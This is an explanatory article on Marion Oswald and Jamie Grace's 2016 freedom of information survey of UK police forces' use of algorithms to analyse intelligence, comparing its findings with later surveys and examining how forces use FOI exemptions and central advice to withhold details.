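# Marion Oswald and Jamie Grace's 2016 freedom of information study of police algorithms in the UK

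## Police intelligence, algorithms and freedom of information in 2016

In February 2016 the legal academics Marion Oswald of the University of Winchester and Jamie Grace of Sheffield Hallam University sent every police force in the United Kingdom a freedom of information (FOI) request asking whether it used algorithms to analyse intelligence. Public bodies must answer such requests unless they have a legal ground for refusing. Six of the 43 responses were yes. Oswald and Grace (2016) reported the replies in *Intelligence, policing and the use of algorithmic analysis* and argued that police use of such tools needed clearer rules and more openness. The article appeared on 18 October 2016 in the first issue of the *Journal of Information Rights, Policy and Practice*.

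Grace and Oswald (2016) had already written that year about how long the police may keep intelligence, in *Being on our radar does not necessarily mean being under our microscope*. The title came from a speech by the head of the security service MI5, and much of the material came from one court case. John Catt, a protester with no record of violence, wanted the Metropolitan Police to delete mentions of him from its records on domestic extremism. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled by four to one that the police could keep them, though the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Catt in 2019. Lord Sumption, in the Supreme Court majority, gave weight to Catt having no file of his own and appearing only in reports about demonstrations and other people. Grace and Oswald replied that this overlooked what databases could do, or would soon be able to do. Once forces merged their record systems,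 they argued, a search would find any mention of a person as easily as an indexed file.

Their main conclusion was that neither the courts nor official guidance had settled what "intelligence" meant, and that the criteria for keeping it lacked clarity and coherence. They wanted legislation to define the categories of information and set common rules for retention. They also suggested a single oversight body, because several national organisations and more than 40 forces were all involved in regulating police databases. They disagreed with each other about whether the Supreme Court had decided Catt's case correctly, but agreed that nobody had paid enough attention to the techniques police used, or might come to use, for analysing stored data electronically. The FOI study addressed that gap.

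### What counts as intelligence

Recorded crime data list offences, such as a burglary at a particular house on a particular date. Intelligence is a broader and less reliable category of information, which police collect and grade for its use in understanding or predicting crime. It may not concern a particular offence, and it need not meet any legal standard of proof. An informant's tip can be intelligence, as can a note that someone spent time with people who had committed crimes.

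Oswald and Grace borrow an example from a police inspectorate report. A person's address is just information, but it may become intelligence if police learn that drugs have been dealt there, even if the resident had no part in the dealing. Crime data can become intelligence in the same way, when an analyst combines them with other information.

Police also use "intelligence" to mean the product of analysis. The College of Policing, the professional body for policing in England and Wales, previously defined it in its *Intelligence management* guidance as "collected information that has been developed for action". It has since defined it as information that evaluation and risk assessment have turned into "actionable insights". Under either definition, a link or risk score that a computer produces can count as intelligence. Oswald and Grace likewise say that algorithms that make predictions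 and allocate risk generate further intelligence. Police can store that output and analyse it again, so an early mistake may affect later analyses.

Police grade intelligence so that they can keep a doubtful report without treating it as fact. Much intelligence is fragmentary or second-hand, and an officer who reads an entry years later, perhaps in another force, cannot question whoever wrote it. In 2016 the standard form was the "5x5x5", named after its three five-point scales for the reliability of the source, the reliability of the information, and who may see it. Forces have since moved to a shorter scheme, 3x5x2. Grading works only if the person or software that next reads the entry takes the grade into account.

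### Why police wanted better analysis

Funding cuts were one reason police forces were drawn to software that was meant to send a smaller workforce to the right places. Central government funding for policing in England and Wales fell by 25% in real terms between 2010-11 and 2015-16, according to the National Audit Office's *Financial sustainability of police forces in England and Wales* (2015). The workforce, excluding volunteer constables, shrank by 36,672 people between March 2010 and September 2014.

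Official interest in predictive policing went back to the start of the cuts. Statewatch's *Predictive policing comes to the UK* quotes a plan for 2010 to 2012 in which the National Policing Improvement Agency, a government body, promised to develop and share "predictive policing and data mining tools". By 2016 the College of Policing, in its National Policing Vision, envisaged officers using predictive analysis and live intelligence on mobile devices. Oswald and Grace cite the document as a call for more predictive policing.

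The other reason was two notorious failures to connect information that police already had. In 2002 Ian Huntley, a school caretaker in Soham, murdered two ten-year-old girls, Holly Wells and Jessica Chapman. Police elsewhere had previously received allegations of sexual offences against Huntley, but the vetting check for his caretaker job did not reveal them. A public inquiry under Sir Michael Bichard reported on the failures in 2004. The inquiry led to the Police National Database, a shared store of intelligence from different forces. ACPO, then the association of chief police officers, dated the database's first phase to June 2011.

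Jimmy Savile, a television presenter who died in 2011, sexually abused children and adults for decades and was never charged. Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC), which inspects forces in England and Wales, later reviewed the police records. Its report *Mistakes were made* (2013) lists an entry in a Metropolitan Police ledger from about 1964, an anonymous letter to the same force in 1998, and complaints from five victims: one to the Metropolitan Police in 2003, three to Surrey Police in 2007 and one to Sussex Police in 2008. The woman who complained in 2003 did not want to support a prosecution, but said she would reconsider if other victims came forward. Others did, but to different forces. Surrey officers searched a national index for Savile's name in 2007 but found neither the 1998 letter nor the 2003 complaint, because the Metropolitan Police had restricted access to both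 records and had not uploaded them. HMIC concluded that the police had missed a chance of a prosecution, though it could not say for certain that one would have followed if someone had put the reports together.

Oswald and Grace present algorithmic analysis as an opportunity to remedy failures like these. The Savile case only partly supports them. Surrey's officers did search, but the records were not there to find, and more sophisticated software would not have found them either. If the records had been there, an ordinary name search would have been enough. Such a search worked a year later, when the index put Sussex officers in touch with Surrey.

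Gaps of this kind were still common when the two academics sent their request. HMIC's *Building the Picture* (2015) examined whether the Savile mistakes could happen again. When HMIC inspected Nottinghamshire Police in June 2014, the force kept its records on child abuse, domestic violence, custody, crime and intelligence in separate, unlinked systems. It had sent no intelligence to the Police National Database since March, when it installed a new intelligence system that could not upload it. Oswald and Grace acknowledge that algorithms can only be as good as the data available to them.

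### Three purposes for algorithms

Oswald and Grace used "algorithmic" to mean computational methods that examine police data to find links, forecast crime or assess risk, though they admitted that all software is algorithmic in the loose sense that it follows rules. They avoided the term "Big Data", reasoning that police databases are often large but mostly too orderly for the term to fit. They sorted the uses of algorithmic analysis in policing into three purposes, with some overlap between them.

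The broadest use is forecasting by area, which helps a force plan and decide where to send patrols. Oswald and Grace's British example is PredPol, an American program that Kent Police used. Jacques (2013), in *Predictive technology gives Kent Police visible presence in community policing*, describes how it directed officers to "boxes" on a map where its algorithm rated crime most likely. Kent began a trial in December 2012 and took the system county-wide in 2013. Kent Online put the cost at £100,000 a year. Street violence in the trial area fell by 6% over four months, but this is weak evidence because violence in one area can easily change that much in four months for other reasons. Kent later dropped the software, and a superintendent told the BBC that it had been "challenging" to show whether it had helped to reduce crime (BBC News, *Kent Police stop using crime predicting software*).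 In early 2016, though, Kent was the best-known British user of predictive policing, so its absence from the study's list of disclosed users is striking.

Tools for linking and evaluating operational intelligence analyse people, objects and events rather than places. They might compare telephone records with travel data, check everyone with access to the secure side of an airport against existing intelligence, or link an anonymous online account to a real name. Network analysis software maps who is in contact with whom and how densely they are connected, which can reveal a member of a group whom investigators had not noticed. Oswald and Grace place the Savile and Soham cases in this category.

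Algorithms used to make decisions about individuals or assess their risk affect people most directly. For examples of these, Oswald and Grace turned to the United States. Police in Chicago had a tool for predicting who was likely to be involved in gun violence, as a shooter or a victim. Northpointe sold software that estimated how likely a defendant was to reoffend, and the estimates informed sentencing and parole. The company said that its formula included factors such as employment and education, but it kept the calculation secret, and critics had accused the software of racial bias. In Britain, the government had for years paid for database-driven tools to predict reoffending in prisons and probation. Outsiders could not easily find out whether British police forces had anything similar.

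### How an FOI request works

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives anyone in the world the right to ask a public authority for recorded information. Each police force is a separate authority. According to College of Policing guidance, a force that receives a valid request must confirm or deny that it holds the information and hand over what it holds. It has 20 working days to respond, or longer if it needs more time to weigh the public interest. It does not have to create new information. A dissatisfied requester can ask the force for an internal review and then complain to the Information Commissioner, the regulator.

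Of the exemptions to these duties, sections 23 and 31 of the Act matter most for police technology. Section 23 covers information from or about security bodies such as MI5. It is absolute, so a force may rely on it however strong the public interest in disclosure. The College's examples include information about counter-terrorism units and about police tactics where security bodies work closely with the police. Section 31 covers information whose release would be likely to harm law enforcement, for instance by helping offenders avoid detection. It is qualified, so the force must apply a public interest test and may withhold the information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

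Section 12 separately allows a force to refuse a request on cost grounds if it would take more than 18 hours to establish whether it holds the information and then to find, retrieve and extract it. Time spent deciding what to black out does not count towards the limit. In practice, the limit favours questions that a force can answer from a central record over those that would require staff to search individual files.

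An ordinary refusal can reveal that a force holds the information requested. If a force declines to release details of its software for tracing covert networks, for example, it admits to having such software. The Act therefore allows a force to "neither confirm nor deny" that it holds information when confirming or denying would itself reveal something exempt. This protects the information only if forces use the reply consistently, including when they have nothing to hide, and the College's guidance says that a force need not check whether it holds the information before replying this way. The reply is therefore no evidence of whether a tool exists. A force can also give a partial version, confirming that it holds some information but refusing to say whether that is all.

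The guidance warns forces that when one force discloses information, it can make another's refusal harder to defend. A central police unit advises on difficult requests, and forces must send it any request that might involve section 23. If someone sends the same question to every force, several of the answers may therefore be based partly on the same advice.

Oswald and Grace cite the Freedom of Information Act 2000 as the framework for their whole survey. That Act covers the police forces of England and Wales and the Police Service of Northern Ireland, but Police Scotland answers requests under the Freedom of Information (Scotland) Act 2002, which has its own commissioner and exemptions. The right to request information is much the same, but the section numbers differ. Section 31 of the Scottish Act covers national security and defence, and section 35 covers law enforcement.

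Oswald and Grace give three reasons for using FOI requests. Searching each force's website, or negotiating access force by force, would have been impractical. A standard request would let them compare the answers by counting them and by reading them closely. They also valued FOI as a "democratising force", a phrase they take from the legal scholars Ashley Savage and Richard Hyde, because it gives an individual researcher a right to an answer even without contacts or an invitation. However, the method keeps researchers at a distance from the people who use the tools. An FOI unit writes the reply based on what the relevant departments tell it they hold, and the researcher cannot see who in the force read the question or what they took "algorithm" to mean.

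## What forces were asked, disclosed and withheld

Oswald and Grace wanted to find out how far police forces used algorithmic or computational software to analyse intelligence, and for what purposes. They also wanted to know how forces handled intelligence in general, and whether any force had disciplined someone for handling it improperly. Finally, they aimed to review any risks in these practices and any differences between forces.

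Oswald and Grace sent every force the same multi-part request in February 2016. They did not use a sample because each force operates separately, so they could not safely generalise from a few. Besides the territorial forces, they wrote to specialist ones such as British Transport Police, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary and the Port of Dover Police. They tried to explain the context and key terms, but accepted that respondents would still interpret the terms in their own ways.

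Replies arrived between 3 March and 15 June. Even a force that received the request on the last day of February would normally have had to answer by the end of March, so the last reply was about 11 weeks late unless the force had extended the deadline or asked for clarification. The study counted 43 responses from 45 forces, because Norfolk and Suffolk replied jointly, as did Warwickshire and West Mercia. Oswald and Grace put the response rate at 90%, which could mean either 45 forces out of 50 or 43 responses out of 48. Their percentages are shares of responses, so a small port force would count as much as the Metropolitan Police.

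### Six responses that disclosed a tool

The main question was whether the force used any computational or algorithmic data analysis or decision-making when analysing intelligence. Six of the 43 responses (14.0%) were yes. They came from seven forces: Avon and Somerset, Devon and Cornwall, Humberside, North Yorkshire, the Police Service of Northern Ireland, and Warwickshire and West Mercia, which responded jointly.

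These forces described very different things. One wrote of "profiling individual risks through to broader forecasts", and another of assessing risk and crime patterns. A third used software to link "entities" in its crime and intelligence system, which in police databases usually means people, addresses, vehicles and telephones. A fourth had one system to clean up raw communications data for use as evidence and another to search across several programs. A fifth used macros, short scripts that automate steps in ordinary office software, to spot series of crimes and pull out key words. The sixth had several tools for evaluating intelligence and assessing the risk and harm from organised crime groups. Oswald and Grace do not name this force, but they describe its area as having particular counter-terrorism challenges, which fits Northern Ireland best.

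A keyword macro and a system for profiling individuals each counted as one yes. Analysts in many other forces may well have used macros too, but a force that did not consider them algorithmic would have answered no. Some answers may therefore have depended on how broadly the person responding read the question.

Four forces said their software assessed and ranked risk, three said it helped to prioritise the intelligence team's work, and three said it supported traditional analysis. Oswald and Grace found examples of all three of their categories among the answers, from area forecasts to risk assessments of individuals. But no force specified the crimes, schemes or laws involved, so they could not tell, for instance, whether any force used a tool to help it apply Clare's Law, under which police may warn someone about a partner's violent past.

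Forces revealed even less about who had built the tools. Three of the six responses gave no answer or only "n/a". One force said a trained member of its staff had built them, and another implied it had created its algorithms internally. Only one said private companies had supplied its systems, which it had then modified. These answers are too limited to show how much police depended on commercial software.

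### Databases and discipline

Forces gave more uniform answers to the question about handling intelligence. Every responding force named at least one nationally recognised database or framework, such as the Police National Database or the 5x5x5 grading form. Five responses mentioned what was probably the same commercial product, a records system made by Niche Technology. One of these responses came from a force that was working on the system with five other forces.

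Forces outside England were more likely to describe local systems. Police Scotland explained that its Scottish Intelligence Database sent information to the Police National Database daily. Other forces listed organised crime group mapping, monitoring of child sexual exploitation and an in-house "Intelligence Triage Model". Oswald and Grace thought that English forces probably used similar methods without mentioning them. A triage model sounds much like the prioritising tools that some forces disclosed as algorithmic, so forces may have reported similar software under different questions.

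The level of detail varied widely. One force wrote 1,068 words and another 636, while one that Oswald and Grace call a "lead" force wrote 47. Two forces referred to "crime data", although the request had asked about intelligence.

Oswald and Grace asked how many officers and staff each force had disciplined in 2013-14 and 2014-15 for not following its intelligence processes. Twenty-six responses contained relevant information, and 15 of those reported that officers had been in trouble. Some had looked people up without authorisation or for non-policing purposes. Others had failed to submit intelligence or had neglected their duty. Another 17 responses gave no figures, because the force held none or because finding them would cost too much. Many forces had no disciplinary category for intelligence, so staff would have had to search the files by hand. The 15 responses are therefore only those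 in which a force could find a case, and they are weak evidence of how common misuse was.

### What forces withheld

In *Algorithmic policing and freedom of information*, a post on the British Society of Criminology's Policing Network blog dated 24 November 2016, Oswald (2016) counted 32 responses that used an exemption. Forces cited section 23, on security bodies, in 27 responses and section 31, on law enforcement, in only five. Four responses cited both sections, so 28 cited at least one. The remaining four may well have relied on the cost limit, which forces used on the discipline question.

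It is odd that so many forces relied on section 23, because the request was about police software and the forces that disclosed tools mostly described ordinary crime analysis. Forces that used the exemption did not have to weigh the public interest, and most of them also refused to confirm or deny that they held information.

Oswald found considerable inconsistency in how forces citing section 31 applied the public interest test. Some gave generic arguments for and against disclosure, while one said only that it had completed a test. Only five responses cited section 31, so the evidence is limited to a few forces, but it suggests that some treated the test as a formality. Oswald was also concerned that inconsistent use of exemptions could harm the police by exposing sensitive information or allowing outsiders to infer what a force could not do.

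### How far the 86% figure holds

Oswald and Grace take the results as an indication that "86% of UK police forces do not currently use any" algorithmic or computational analysis of intelligence, which they concede may seem surprising. The percentage is actually the share of responses, 37 out of 43, that did not disclose a tool. Counting forces instead of responses gives a similar figure of 84%, since seven of 45 forces disclosed use.

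The larger difficulty is that a force that disclosed nothing did not necessarily deny using the software. Oswald and Grace write that the 86% "answered that they did not" use it. That is hard to reconcile with the 27 responses citing section 23, most of which included a refusal to confirm or deny. Both can be true if the refusals concerned a different question, or if forces said no and then declined to say whether they held anything else. Neither the article nor the blog post shows which question each exemption applied to.

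The published counts limit how wrong the figure could be. The following calculation, which is not Oswald and Grace's, makes the extreme assumption that every exemption in a non-disclosing response hid a tool. If all six disclosing responses also cited an exemption, 26 of the 32 exemptions were in non-disclosing responses, and adding the six gives 32 users. If none of the six did, all 32 exemptions were in non-disclosing responses, and the total is 38.

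| Assumption | Responses with a tool, out of 43 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the six that disclosed a tool had one | 6 | 14% |
| Section 23 or 31 always hid a tool | 28 to 34 | 65% to 79% |
| Any exemption always hid a tool | 32 to 38 | 74% to 88% |

The higher figures are far too high to serve as estimates, because some exemptions must have concerned discipline and forces can cite other exemptions even when they have nothing to withhold. But there is also little firm evidence that forces were not using tools, since only five to 11 responses, or 12% to 26%, neither disclosed a tool nor used an exemption.

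The question was about intelligence, so a force that ran mapping software on recorded crime could truthfully answer no. The Metropolitan Police replied to the request but was not among the forces that disclosed use. Police FOI advisers later acknowledged that the force had trialled crime-mapping products from the American data company Palantir in 2016. The trial may have begun after the reply, or used only crime data.

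A broader request can be harder for a force to answer. In 2026 someone asked Humberside Police, which had disclosed a tool ten years earlier, to list every system that used data analysis, risk assessment or artificial intelligence to support police decisions. The force refused on cost grounds, saying that it had "a number of systems, many of which may be relevant", and that staff would have to consult departments across the force. It also warned against comparing its answer with those of other forces, a comparison that Oswald and Grace had designed their standard request to allow.

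Oswald and Grace were open about most of these limits. Their abstract calls the result a "partial picture", and the article notes that some forces never replied, that people interpreted the terms differently and that exemptions probably hid part of the truth. They add that the exemptions might have concealed more tools or further gaps in what forces could do. By November, Oswald was no longer using the 86% figure and wrote only that "a relatively small number of forces" appeared to use such analysis. She still thought the results might support the policing scholar Adrian James's view that the police were failing to make the best use of their intelligence. The responses support that view only weakly, because a force that had no tools could look the same as one that didn't disclose them.

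### How central advice shapes the replies

The police unit that advises forces on FOI requests, usually called the central referral unit, is part of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the work of chief officers. The unit was already controversial before the 2016 study. The NPCC's *We are taking seriously concerns about Freedom of Information advice on RIPA* (November 2014) responded to complaints in the trade magazine *Press Gazette* about the unit's advice on requests about surveillance powers.

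As well as explaining the law, the unit develops policy, gives national police leaders a say in disclosure decisions and manages "intelligence in relation to misuse of the legislation", according to the College of Policing. If the rule on referring section 23 requests already applied in 2016, the unit should have seen Oswald and Grace's request, but neither author mentions the unit, and what advice it gave, if any, is unknown.

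In November 2016 the campaign group Privacy International asked several forces about IMSI catchers, devices that imitate phone masts to identify nearby mobile phones. According to Privacy International's *We can confirm that the police can no longer deny*, every force refused to confirm or deny that it held any information on the subject, including legislation. They included Avon and Somerset, Warwickshire and West Mercia, all of which had disclosed algorithmic tools to Oswald and Grace that spring. In 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) decided that forces could not refuse to confirm or deny holding legislation, codes of practice and marketing material, but could do so for purchase records and internal policies.

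The unit advised forces 1,706 times in the first three months of 2024, or on about one request in 11, according to the BBC's *Police unit dubbed 'authoritarian censor'*. Surrey Police made 39 referrals in that period, six of them mandatory, according to the Epsom and Ewell Times' *Concerns over secretive policing include Surrey* (2025), which used the BBC's data. Sixteen forces gave the BBC information about crimes linked to synthetic opioids, then retracted it at the unit's request. The unit told the BBC that it only made recommendations and acted in line with the law.

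The unit explained its reasoning in more detail in emails about Palantir. In 2022 a journalist asked forces whether they had bought or tried the company's software. The unit told forces that had not already acknowledged using it to refuse to confirm or deny that they had. Forces that had acknowledged it could point to what was already public, but were told not to say whether there was anything more. At first the unit said this was needed to protect covert software. After the journalist challenged the refusals, its manager conceded that Palantir's products were "not necessarily for covert use", but said the policy covered all software unless the police had acknowledged it nationally, as they had with Microsoft's. One reason was that naming software might help hackers.

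In emails to forces, the NPCC (2024) reaffirmed this policy even though a Palantir contract had by then appeared on a government website. The unit circulated a template public interest test, written by the Metropolitan Police, and told forces to replace the Met's name with their own. Forces had applied the test inconsistently in 2016, but now they could all copy the same one, which already included the conclusion. According to the template, the harm was greater if someone put the same request to several forces, because criminals could then map which forces used what. In March 2025 the unit said that forces needed to be consistent when people used FOI "to work out exactly what products or tools are being used", which is much the same as what anyone repeating Oswald and Grace's survey would be trying to do.

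The argument about mapping has some merit for a tool that offenders could evade if they knew about it. It is much weaker for general software, which the unit's manager admitted the policy also covered, and it evidently did not persuade some forces. Colbert (2025), in *UK police forces dodge questions on Palantir*, reports that the campaign group Good Law Project asked 45 forces about contracts with Palantir and that 35 refused to answer. But Gwent Police said its procurement department knew of none, and South Wales, South Yorkshire and Police Scotland said they could find no record of any. Police Scotland had received the unit's advice.

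The regulator has since rejected some of the refusals. In the ICO's *Chief Constable Surrey Police* (2025), the Commissioner found that Surrey could not rely on national security or law enforcement to refuse to confirm or deny that it held information on Palantir. The Commissioner reached the same decision on Cambridgeshire, Hertfordshire and Nottinghamshire that day. But in the ICO's *National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC)* (2026), decided in January, the Commissioner accepted a refusal to confirm or deny on national security grounds. The request was about Dataminr, a company that sells alerts drawn from public online data.

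The Palantir cases also show why exemptions can't be used to count hidden tools. Cambridgeshire later admitted to a Palantir pilot in 2025, and Good Law Project found that the force had paid the company £11,998 that October. Merseyside, however, had cited section 31 to withhold a draft data protection assessment for a proposal it never took forward, according to the ICO's *Chief Constable Merseyside Police* (2025).

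Critics also object that the unit knows who is asking. Public bodies are supposed to treat FOI requests alike whoever sends them, but the unit recorded whether requesters worked for the media. It told the BBC that the principle did not bind it because it was only an adviser, but that it would stop the practice from March 2025. By October the BBC was reporting that the unit had abandoned its promise to stop recording identities. Big Brother Watch, which complained to the regulator about the unit, summarised that report in *BBC* (2025). The ICO had already said, in a comment in Democracy for Sale's *Uncovered*, that forces could seek central advice as long as they still met their deadlines and disregarded who was asking.

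A year later George Greenwood, a *Times* reporter, wrote in Relight My FOIA's *Watching the watchers* (2026) that forces were still routinely passing on requesters' names. Greenwood had asked several large forces how often they sought court orders for information from cryptocurrency exchanges. Most sent identically worded refusals, and Greenwood's request for personal data held by the unit showed that the unit had coordinated these responses. Police Scotland supplied everything Greenwood had asked for.

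## How later counts compare

### Kent and Durham

Oswald and Grace name Kent Police as a user of PredPol, but Kent is not on the list of forces that disclosed a tool. Kent later told the left-wing news site The Canary that it had used predictive policing in 2013 and had decided in 2018 not to renew the contract (Jameela, 2021, *FOI requests reveal which police forces use crime prediction software*). Kent was therefore still paying for the software when it received the request.

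Kent may not have replied. Oswald and Grace do not list the forces that failed to reply, but a 90% response rate leaves only about five, so this is unlikely. Kent more likely cited an exemption, as many forces did, though it would have been strange to withhold its use of PredPol when the press had already covered it. Still, Kent was not publicising the software. Oswald searched the force's website for "PredPol" in November 2016 and found nothing.

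The survey missed PredPol even though it was in use. The best explanation is probably that the question focused on intelligence, while PredPol worked mainly from recorded crime. But other forces mentioned "crime patterns" and "broader forecasts" in their answers to the same question, so not all of them read it strictly. The published results are not enough to confirm the reason.

Durham Constabulary is also missing from the list, but its absence is easier to explain. Its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) uses machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from past cases, to estimate how likely a person under arrest is to offend again. It was meant to help custody officers identify people whose risk was low enough for Checkpoint, a programme offered as an alternative to prosecution. The civil liberties group Liberty (2019) says that Durham has used HART since 2016, but does not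 give a month. Grace (2019), in *'Algorithmic impropriety' in UK policing?*, describes the force as still training the tool for officers' future use.

If Grace is right, Durham had no working tool to disclose in February 2016, and a question about current use would not have covered one in development. A force might also not have thought of HART's data as intelligence, since the 34 pieces of information it used included age, gender and postcode. Durham is therefore much weaker evidence than Kent that the survey missed tools in use.

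### From six responses to 14 forces

Liberty sent 90 FOI requests to forces across the UK for its report *Policing by Machine*. It found 14 forces that had used, were using or planned to use programs that predict where crime will happen, or who will commit it or be a victim of it. Grace cited this figure alongside the 2016 one in a footnote supporting a remark that algorithmic decision-making in the justice system "does appear to be proliferating". It may well have been, but comparing these two figures can't establish that.

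The six in the 2016 study were responses from seven forces, whereas Liberty counted forces. Liberty's lists add up to 14 only if Warwickshire and West Mercia count separately, so the like-for-like comparison is seven forces against 14.

Liberty also included past use and future plans, whereas Oswald and Grace asked what forces were using at the time. Cheshire, for example, told The Canary that it had taken part in a short trial in 2015 and decided against the software. Liberty counted Cheshire in 2019, but the force could truthfully have answered no to Oswald and Grace in early 2016.

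Liberty also asked about a different subject, which was prediction using any kind of data. Oswald and Grace asked about computational analysis of intelligence, whether or not it was predictive. A crime-mapping program could therefore count for Liberty but not for Oswald and Grace, while a macro that pulls key words out of intelligence reports could count for them but not for Liberty.

The names on the two lists confirm that the surveys measured different things. Of the seven forces from 2016, only Avon and Somerset, Warwickshire and West Mercia reappear in Liberty's results, while Devon and Cornwall, Humberside, North Yorkshire and the Police Service of Northern Ireland are missing. Liberty counted past use, so abandoning their tools would not alone explain why these four are absent. Either their tools were not predictive in Liberty's sense or the forces answered Liberty differently.

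Of the 14 forces Liberty named, 11 had disclosed no tool in 2016. Only about five forces failed to reply that year, so at least six of the 11 must have replied without disclosing one. Oswald and Grace name four of them among their respondents: the Metropolitan Police, Greater Manchester, West Midlands and West Yorkshire. Some of the 11 probably acquired their software later. Together the two surveys name 18 forces.

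### Other surveys, other words

The Canary got a much lower number in 2021, when it asked forces whether they used any data-driven techniques, what the software was and what it cost. Five forces described something relevant. West Yorkshire had a patrol-planning program from University College London, Humberside was trialling a predictive algorithm, and Hampshire named a forecasting product. West Midlands had built models of serious violence and of people's chances of moving into high-harm offending, while Avon and Somerset listed risk models and social network analysis.

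Another 22 forces said they did not use predictive policing or held no information on it, and Jameela does not separate the two answers. Six of the 22 were on Liberty's list. When The Canary asked about the mismatch, Kent, Cheshire and Warwickshire said their involvement was in the past. If the surveys were read as a series, police use of algorithms would appear to have doubled between 2016 and 2019 and then fallen by almost two-thirds in under three years.

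Some forces had in fact stopped using their tools. Fieke Jansen, a researcher at the Data Justice Lab, told The Canary that because of budget cuts "a lot of predictive policing models stop and start frequently". A survey of current use can therefore miss a tool that a force stopped using a few months earlier, which a survey of past use would still count.

*Artificial intelligence in the police force*, Grimond and Singh's briefing for the Royal Society of Arts (RSA), describes another survey of every UK force. They asked whether forces were using artificial intelligence or automated decision systems "to make policing decisions", what training and guidelines they gave staff, and whether they had consulted the public. Only a small minority would confirm whether they used such systems, so the survey is a better measure of forces' willingness to answer than of what they had.

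The phrase "to make policing decisions" also makes it easy for a force to answer no, because police usually describe their software as advising an officer, who then makes the decision. A request that Gwent Police (2023) answered avoided this problem by defining "digital decision tools" to include software that only gives an officer information or recommendations. It also covered any kind of police data, so it would have included both PredPol and HART, which the 2016 question could have missed.

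Amnesty International UK's 2025 report *Automated Racism* gives the highest count. It found that at least 33 forces had used predictive systems. Of these, 32 had used tools that make predictions about places and 11 had used tools that make predictions about individuals, so ten must have used both. Amnesty calls the total almost three-quarters of UK forces. That fits the 45 territorial forces, excluding specialist ones such as British Transport Police, which the 2016 study included.

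Amnesty's figure counts forces that have ever used predictive policing, so it can only go up. It is also based on a broad definition of prediction. Amnesty's examples include a Greater Manchester database of suspected gang members, which it describes as profiling based on suspicion or perception. Amnesty wants the government to ban predictive policing, so it has a reason to define the practice broadly, though a narrow definition has problems too. The Metropolitan Police was among the 22 forces that gave The Canary a negative answer in 2021, although according to Amnesty, a risk-mapping method had been influencing the force's work in parts of Lambeth and Southwark from September 2020.

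| Survey | What it counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oswald and Grace, 2016 | Tools in use for analysing intelligence | 6 responses, from 7 forces |
| Liberty, 2019 | Predictive tools in past, present or planned use | 14 forces |
| Grimond and Singh | AI or automated systems used to make policing decisions | A "small minority" would confirm either way |
| Jameela, 2021 | Data-driven techniques in use, on trial or in development | 5 forces |
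| Amnesty International UK, 2025 | Predictive tools that forces had ever used | At least 33 forces |

The dates when forces began using specific tools are better evidence of growth than any of these totals. Amnesty says that West Midlands Police has used predictive maps for knife crime since 2021 and for serious violence since 2022, so neither system could have appeared in a 2016 reply. Kent's decision to stop using PredPol in 2018 is evidence against growth. Nobody has published a full list of when forces started and stopped using such tools, so the overall rate of growth is unknown.

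### Humberside's answers over ten years

Humberside Police disclosed a tool in 2016 but did not appear in Liberty's results. In 2021 it told The Canary that it was trialling a predictive algorithm about which there was "currently no further information available". In September 2026 it refused the request for a list of all its data-driven systems on cost grounds.

The 2026 request was worded to avoid ambiguity. It covered systems in use, on trial, on order or in development, and anything that presented "patterns, trends, associations, links, risks" or produced scores, alerts or prioritised lists. It included software that only gave officers background information and software that the force did not call artificial intelligence. Forces were asked for each system's name, purpose and status, whether any data came from outside the police, and a copy of any data protection assessment.

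All the tools that forces described in 2016, including the macros, would probably have met this definition. Forces normally have to help a requester narrow a request that is too expensive, but Humberside Police said it could not see how to narrow this one.

A researcher counting disclosures would have to record this reply as a refusal, even though Humberside confirmed that it held the information. The reply also suggests that the force had no central list of its analytical systems, since staff would have had to ask around to compile one. If other forces are in the same position, a researcher has to choose between a narrow request that misses tools and a broad one that exceeds the cost limit.

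### What police said in interviews

Interviews can help explain why the replies vary so much. In November 2021, the government launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a voluntary template for public bodies to describe their algorithmic tools. For *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency* (2023), Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues, including Oswald, asked 16 people in policing what they thought of the standard. They held the interviews in February and March 2022, while officials were piloting it. Ten interviewees came from police organisations and six from the commercial side, including consultants.

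Most interviewees thought openness could build public trust and let forces learn from one another's mistakes. But one police interviewee expected any exemptions from the Standard to cause the same disparities as exemptions under FOI law, which "some forces will apply … more rigorously than others". Six years earlier, Oswald had drawn a similar conclusion from the written replies.

Another person in policing worried that a complete public list of algorithms would reveal what the police did not have. Oswald and Grace had guessed in 2016 that exemptions might be hiding gaps as well as tools, and this person gave that as a reason for secrecy. The same person reported a growing number of detailed FOI requests from journalists and academics, and feared that partial answers would alarm people rather than reassure them. Someone else in policing was more relaxed and called such requests "an accepted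 part of doing business".

Interviewees were also generally unclear about which tools the Standard covered, and some wondered whether it included software for personnel or maintenance. One police interviewee wanted a shared glossary, because otherwise "you're just going to get 43 different languages". These interviewees had experience of algorithmic tools and had received the questions in advance. Many FOI officers in 2016 presumably had less technical knowledge, so they probably did not all understand "algorithmic" in the same way.

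The interviews are also relevant to the police argument that disclosure helps criminals. A commercial interviewee thought that offenders could exploit a tool for predicting which crimes are solvable if they knew the few pieces of evidence it relied on. The same person did not expect this in domestic abuse cases, where people are often too emotional to plan around an algorithm.

Zilka and colleagues call their study exploratory. The 16 interviewees had volunteered, so they may have been keener on transparency than most of their peers, and they did not cover the full range of seniority. Interviews with so few people also could not establish how many tools British police were using.

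### The PROBabLE Futures map

Transparency records can reveal tools that an FOI survey has missed. Thames Valley Police was one of the forces that told The Canary in 2021, in response to an FOI request, that they did not use predictive policing or held no information on it. In 2022 it and Hampshire took part in the pilot of the Standard with a tool for assessing the risk of domestic abuse. Thames Valley's answer is compatible with this if the tool was still in development in 2021 or if the force did not regard it as predictive policing.

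PROBabLE Futures, a four-year, £4.2 million research project, combined public records with interviews on a larger scale. Northumbria University leads it with five other universities, and Oswald, who had moved to Northumbria, is on the team. Between May 2025 and January 2026, the researchers interviewed police officers, government officials, lawyers, oversight bodies, academics and technology companies. They published an interactive map in June 2026.

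The map lists 70 tools in the criminal justice system of England and Wales. According to Northumbria University, 27 were live and about 34 were on trial, which leaves around nine in development. Commercial suppliers provided 52% of the tools. This is a real improvement on what was known in 2016, when half of the disclosing responses contained no useful answer about who had built the tools.

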